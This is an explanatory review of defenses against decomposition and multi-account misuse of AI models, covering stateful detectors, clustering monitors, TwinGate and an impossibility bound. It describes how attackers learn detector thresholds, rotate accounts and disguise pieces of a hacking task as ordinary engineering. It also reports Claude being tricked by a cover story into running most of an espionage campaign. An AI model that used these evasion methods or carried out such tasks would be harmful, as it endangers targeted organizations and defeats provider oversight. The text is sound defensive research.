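Stateful detection began with attacks on image classifiers, in which someone changes a picture slightly until the model mislabels it. An attacker who can't see inside the model needs a long series of nearly identical queries to find such a change. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) stored each account's queries and flagged any new image that was too close to its nearest neighbours among them. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% and noted that a lower rate might be needed in practice. They also designed an attack that hides the similarity between queries, and their defense withstood it.

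The defense by Chen and colleagues did not withstand a later attack by Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), described in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. The attacker sends trial queries, learns from the rejections how much similarity the detector tolerates, and then stays below that level. Success rates rose from close to 0% against the best defense to almost 100% against all four defenses in the study.

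The padding attack in the BSD paper is cruder because it doesn't learn from refusals. An attacker could learn from each refusal which sub-questions look too suspicious. Chen and colleagues had suggested delaying a ban by a random number of queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered it. Silent review also hides this from the attacker, unlike an instant block.

Defending a language model is harder in one respect. The image attacks needed queries that resembled each other, so the detector could look for similarity, but the sub-questions of a decomposed task can be about quite different things. The buffer defense therefore has to select queries by how suspicious they look, and a good decomposition makes them look harmless.

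Chen and colleagues measured the cost of an attack by how many accounts the attacker would lose before succeeding. Feng and colleagues thought extra accounts were so cheap that anyone could easily break a defense that stores queries separately for each account. The buffer defense also stores queries separately for each account.

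## What happens when an attacker uses many accounts?

An attacker who spreads twelve sub-questions over twelve accounts leaves only one question in each history that the buffer defense keeps. In the BSD paper, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume one stable account per user. They concede that a determined attacker could rotate accounts, but argue that this is burdensome because the attacker must keep opening accounts and finding new payment or verification details. Providers could make rotation harder with identity checks like those banks must make on new customers. Rotation might also produce patterns that a provider can detect.

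How much this deters an attacker depends on who the attacker is. As an invented example, if an account costs $2, twelve accounts cost $24. If identity checks raise the price to $100 each, the twelve cost $1,200, which might deter a lone amateur but would hardly matter to a government.

### An espionage campaign in many small tasks

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also point to the 2025 cyber-espionage campaign, in which Anthropic did act against accounts. Its Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted the operation, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group tricked Claude with a story about a cybersecurity firm testing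 defenses. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on attacks spread over many accounts, write that a program outside Claude split up the attack and made the pieces look like defensive work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and added classifiers.

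The case shows that a provider can connect sessions and act on the accounts behind them. It is weaker evidence about accounts that a provider can't connect because, as the BSD paper acknowledges, Anthropic does not specify how the group divided its activity among identities. The group also used a cover story, so the attack combined decomposition with a jailbreak.

### Grouping requests from different users

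Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of this kind so they could test a defense against it. A supervising model receives a hacking task and hands out pieces of it to agents, which are models that can run programs and use other tools. Each agent works in a separate conversation, and the supervisor presents its piece as ordinary engineering work. The supervisor was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, and the agents ran on the stronger GPT-5.2. On ten hard puzzles from Cybench, a set of security-competition problems, the supervisor solved none on its own and 36.7% with the agents' help. A standard stateless monitor caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

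As in BSD, the uplift depends on the attacker's own model. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% of the puzzles both alone and with disguised help from GPT-5.2.

First, a standard monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. Another model turns the request and its context into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares this vector with the average vector of each existing cluster, which can contain requests from different users. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing a request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every past request.

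The defense keeps the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When a new request looks suspicious but not enough to refuse immediately, or when several requests in its cluster look moderately suspicious, a language model reads the requests together and decides whether to refuse. For example, suppose the provider refuses any request that scores above 0.9 and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores total more than 2.5. Five requests in one cluster, each from a different account and each scoring 0.6, would all pass the standard monitor, but their total of 3.0 would trigger a review.

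Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid their attacks among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of the attack's harmful requests. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Clustering monitor: recall | Clustering monitor: FPR | Standard monitor: recall | Standard monitor: FPR |
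|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | 65.8% | 1.47% | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The clustering monitor does better than the standard monitor in every row, but the first two rows don't isolate the effect of extra traffic because they also use different false positive rates. The standard monitor judges each conversation alone, so its fall from 75% to 55% probably reflects a stricter threshold. It is fairer to compare how many benign conversations the clustering monitor flags when it catches about 85% of attacks. It flagged roughly 3% with 10 times as much benign traffic, and 4.30% with 100 times as much.

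These error rates are still high for a deployed product. With 272 attack conversations among 27,200 benign ones, a 1.47% false positive rate means about 400 benign conversations contain a refusal, while a third of attacks go through. The benign traffic came from public records of agents that write code or browse the web, and the test policy treated exploits for security competitions as forbidden, so the results are weak evidence of how often the monitor would obstruct professional security testers. The reviewing model's instructions include a warning that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

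Speed is less of a problem. For about 99% of requests, the delay was close to the standard monitor's, because the system rarely calls the reviewing model. The rest took noticeably longer.

Six testers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They found that it sometimes split one attack between neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The final design reduces both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different identities. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues write that stateful monitoring "does not solve distributed misuse", since an attacker who works hard to disguise the requests can still complete part of a task.

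### Linking requests that don't look alike

Clustering by meaning can miss a decomposition whose parts concern different subjects, as the museum questions do. Sun, Li and colleagues designed TwinGate for this problem. They trained a small model to give similar vectors to all the pieces of one malicious task, however different they look. TwinGate uses no account, address or session data, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker evade it.

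When a request arrives, TwinGate looks for an earlier one that means almost the same thing and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision. This keeps common harmless questions from triggering alarms. If it finds none, it compares the request's vector from the trained model with those of earlier requests, and blocks the request if any of them is close enough. TwinGate can therefore stop an attack at its second piece. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers.

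Sun, Li and colleagues measured TwinGate's recall at more than 76%, with a false positive rate below 0.2%, on a dataset of 3.62 million requests that they built themselves. They also ran live trials with an automated attacker, which succeeded 99% of the time without a defense and 9% of the time against TwinGate. When the attacker had access to TwinGate's design and internal parameters, its success rate rose to 18%.

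The false positive rate on this dataset is probably lower than it would be for specialists. The malicious tasks came from collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench, while the benign ones came from general instruction sets. Sun, Li and colleagues also discarded every benign request that a safety filter flagged. The benign and malicious requests therefore differ in subject as well as purpose, and honest questions about sensitive subjects are likely to be scarce. A detector could do well partly by recognizing dangerous subjects.

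### One attacker or three strangers?

Suppose the chatbot receives the three quiz questions from three phones, one question from each. Three museum visitors who are strangers may have asked one each, or one player may have asked all three by borrowing two friends' phones. The chatbot receives the same questions from the same phones in the same order either way. A monitor that has only this record must make the same decisions in both cases, so it can't stop the player without also refusing a stranger.

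Sun, Zhao and colleagues, two of whom also worked on TwinGate, turned this argument into a proof in August 2026. They assume that attackers can open accounts the provider can't link and combine the answers outside its system, and that honest users make the same requests. Their ideal defender has unlimited computing power, remembers every request and knows exactly what each one contributes to a harmful task, but does not know who will combine the answers. Better language models can't supply this information, because they can only infer things from the same record of requests.

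They conclude that remembering past requests helps only if the requests are grouped by who combines the answers. Keeping a separate history for each account splits up the requests of an attacker who uses many accounts. A single history for everyone avoids this, but it also groups unrelated users who happen to ask for different parts of the same task.

For an attacker who gets one attempt at each step, they calculated the best possible trade-off:

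attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

Attack success is the attacker's success rate on the least protected task. B is the average number of honest requests that the provider is willing to block. D is the number of honest users who request the least requested step of each harmful task, added up over all tasks.

The formula holds because the provider cannot tell the attacker's request from the honest ones. To stop a task, the provider needs to block only one step, ideally the one with the fewest honest requests. If it blocks the attacker's version of that step with probability r, it must block each honest version with the same probability. Doing this for every task blocks at least D × r honest requests. If the provider can block at most B honest requests, it can therefore stop the attacker with a probability of at most B/D.

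Suppose 50 honest visitors to the museum ask about the opening date, 20 about the paintings' dates and 5 about left-handed painters. With only one quiz to protect, D is 5. Refusing to answer anyone's question about left-handed painters stops the cheat, but leaves 5 of the 75 honest questions unanswered. If the museum will refuse only 2 honest questions on average, the cheat succeeds 1 − 2/5 = 60% of the time.

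Sun, Zhao and colleagues applied the formula to 91 harmful programming tasks with 365 steps in total, about four per task. In the simplest version, one honest user requests each step, so there are 365 honest requests and D is 91. Full protection means blocking one step of every task, which also blocks 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%. If the provider blocks no more than 1% of honest requests, it can block 3.65 on average, and the attacker still succeeds 96% of the time.

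Full protection blocks 17.5% of the 11,393 honest requests actually collected for these steps. This share is lower than it would be if every step had the same number of honest requests, because the provider can choose to block the steps that have fewer.

The trade-off is much better if honest users have recognizable histories. When the honest requests for each step came from the same established group and the attacker's came from new accounts, refusing the new accounts gave full protection with a burden on honest users of about 0.8%. This is good evidence for using account age and history as signals, although doing so shifts the burden onto honest new users. Repeated attempts weaken all of this protection further.

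### Why both monitors did so much worse

Sun, Zhao and colleagues also tested adapted versions of both monitors. They allowed each monitor to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same steps and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. Neither monitor had a useful setting within these limits. The settings the researchers chose on separate calibration data blocked nothing, so the attacker succeeded every time.

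The main difference from the earlier tests is the matched controls, benign users who ask for the same things as the attacker. The original evaluations of the clustering monitor and TwinGate did not include such users. A monitor can achieve a low false positive rate on ordinary traffic by learning which requests could contribute to an attack, but this does not help it distinguish an attacker from an honest user with the same need.

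Sun, Zhao and colleagues also designed the test to rule out this distinction. For each step, they rotated which of the interchangeable requests counted as the attacker's, so its wording could not give the attacker away. Real attackers may be less careful. Weak models leave traces of the original purpose in their sub-questions, and the testers in Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' experiment reused their attacks across identities. The results therefore apply to a very careful attacker, and a monitor could do better against a careless one.

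The adapted monitors also had limitations that the originals did not. The clustering monitor used a small judge with 2 billion parameters instead of GPT-4.1-mini, and this judge read only the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the matched requests in the main test opened with a longer passage of background text, so the judge never reached their questions. When Sun, Zhao and colleagues removed that text, the judge gave almost every request the same score. These results are poor evidence of how the original monitor would perform.

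TwinGate at first received less than 5% of a typical request. After a repair, it could partly distinguish requests for the tasks' steps from ordinary traffic (AUC 0.78). It did no better than guessing at distinguishing the original attack requests from the matched ones (AUC 0.496), and it still had no usable setting.

The tasks are synthetic programming exercises, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues note that public data does not show how often real users combine answers across accounts. The weak judge and the shortened requests don't affect the proof, but it assumes that honest users ask for every step, and nobody has measured how common that is for the most dangerous biology tasks. If almost no honest person requests a particular step, D is small and the provider can block that step while refusing few honest users.

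A provider may be able to tolerate even a large D when refusals are measured across all its traffic. In one of the simulated traffic streams, requests for the tasks' steps made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so denying a quarter of them would affect only about one benign request in 6,400. Sun, Zhao and colleagues warn that this way of counting can make a defense seem less burdensome than it is. The warning is fair, because the refusals fall on a small group whose work may depend on the answers. But for tasks that could kill many people, a provider could reasonably accept these refusals if it gave this group another way to get the answers.

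### Identity checks and verified access

One option is to verify users before they ask. OpenAI has given organizations, including UK banks, access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialist security model, according to *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, from the accountancy body ICAEW. The provider then doesn't have to infer from a few queries whether a security question is legitimate. A bank can easily prove what it is, but a student, an independent researcher or a small laboratory in a poorer country may struggle to.

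Sun, Zhao and colleagues list other measures that would add the missing information or limit what attackers can do with the answers. Reputation, payment checks and limits on the number of requests make new identities harder to obtain and use. Restricted tools and sandboxes (closed environments for running code) limit what a user can take away. The researchers acknowledge that all of these measures make access more difficult, and that attackers can still try to evade them.

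An identity check also shows only who opened the account. The owner may sell it, lend it or have it stolen, and the provider then attributes the attacker's queries to the wrong person. A business account may serve thousands of customers through one company's app. Their combined questions could look like a decomposition attack, and banning the account would cut off all of them.

Monitoring also affects the privacy of people who never ask about dangerous subjects. A provider that checks identity documents and stores query histories can connect a named person to questions about illness, debt or politics, and so can anyone who steals the data. A monitor that groups requests across accounts can work without names, but it may show the same reviewer conversations from people who don't know each other.

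TwinGate uses no identity data, but it has to keep a record of what everyone asks. In its tests, one graphics processor held six million requests, which is 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests per second. Sun, Li and colleagues write that keeping such records indefinitely would violate privacy principles. They found that merging similar records let TwinGate work almost as well with a quarter of the storage. Keeping records longer would catch slower attackers, but the provider would also hold more information about everyone else.

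Privacy-preserving credentials, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues include in their list, might ease this conflict. A trusted body could check a person's identity once and issue a digital token. The person could then use the token to prove to a provider that they hold only one account, without giving their name. The provider could require the token only for detailed questions on a few dangerous subjects, so most people would never need one.
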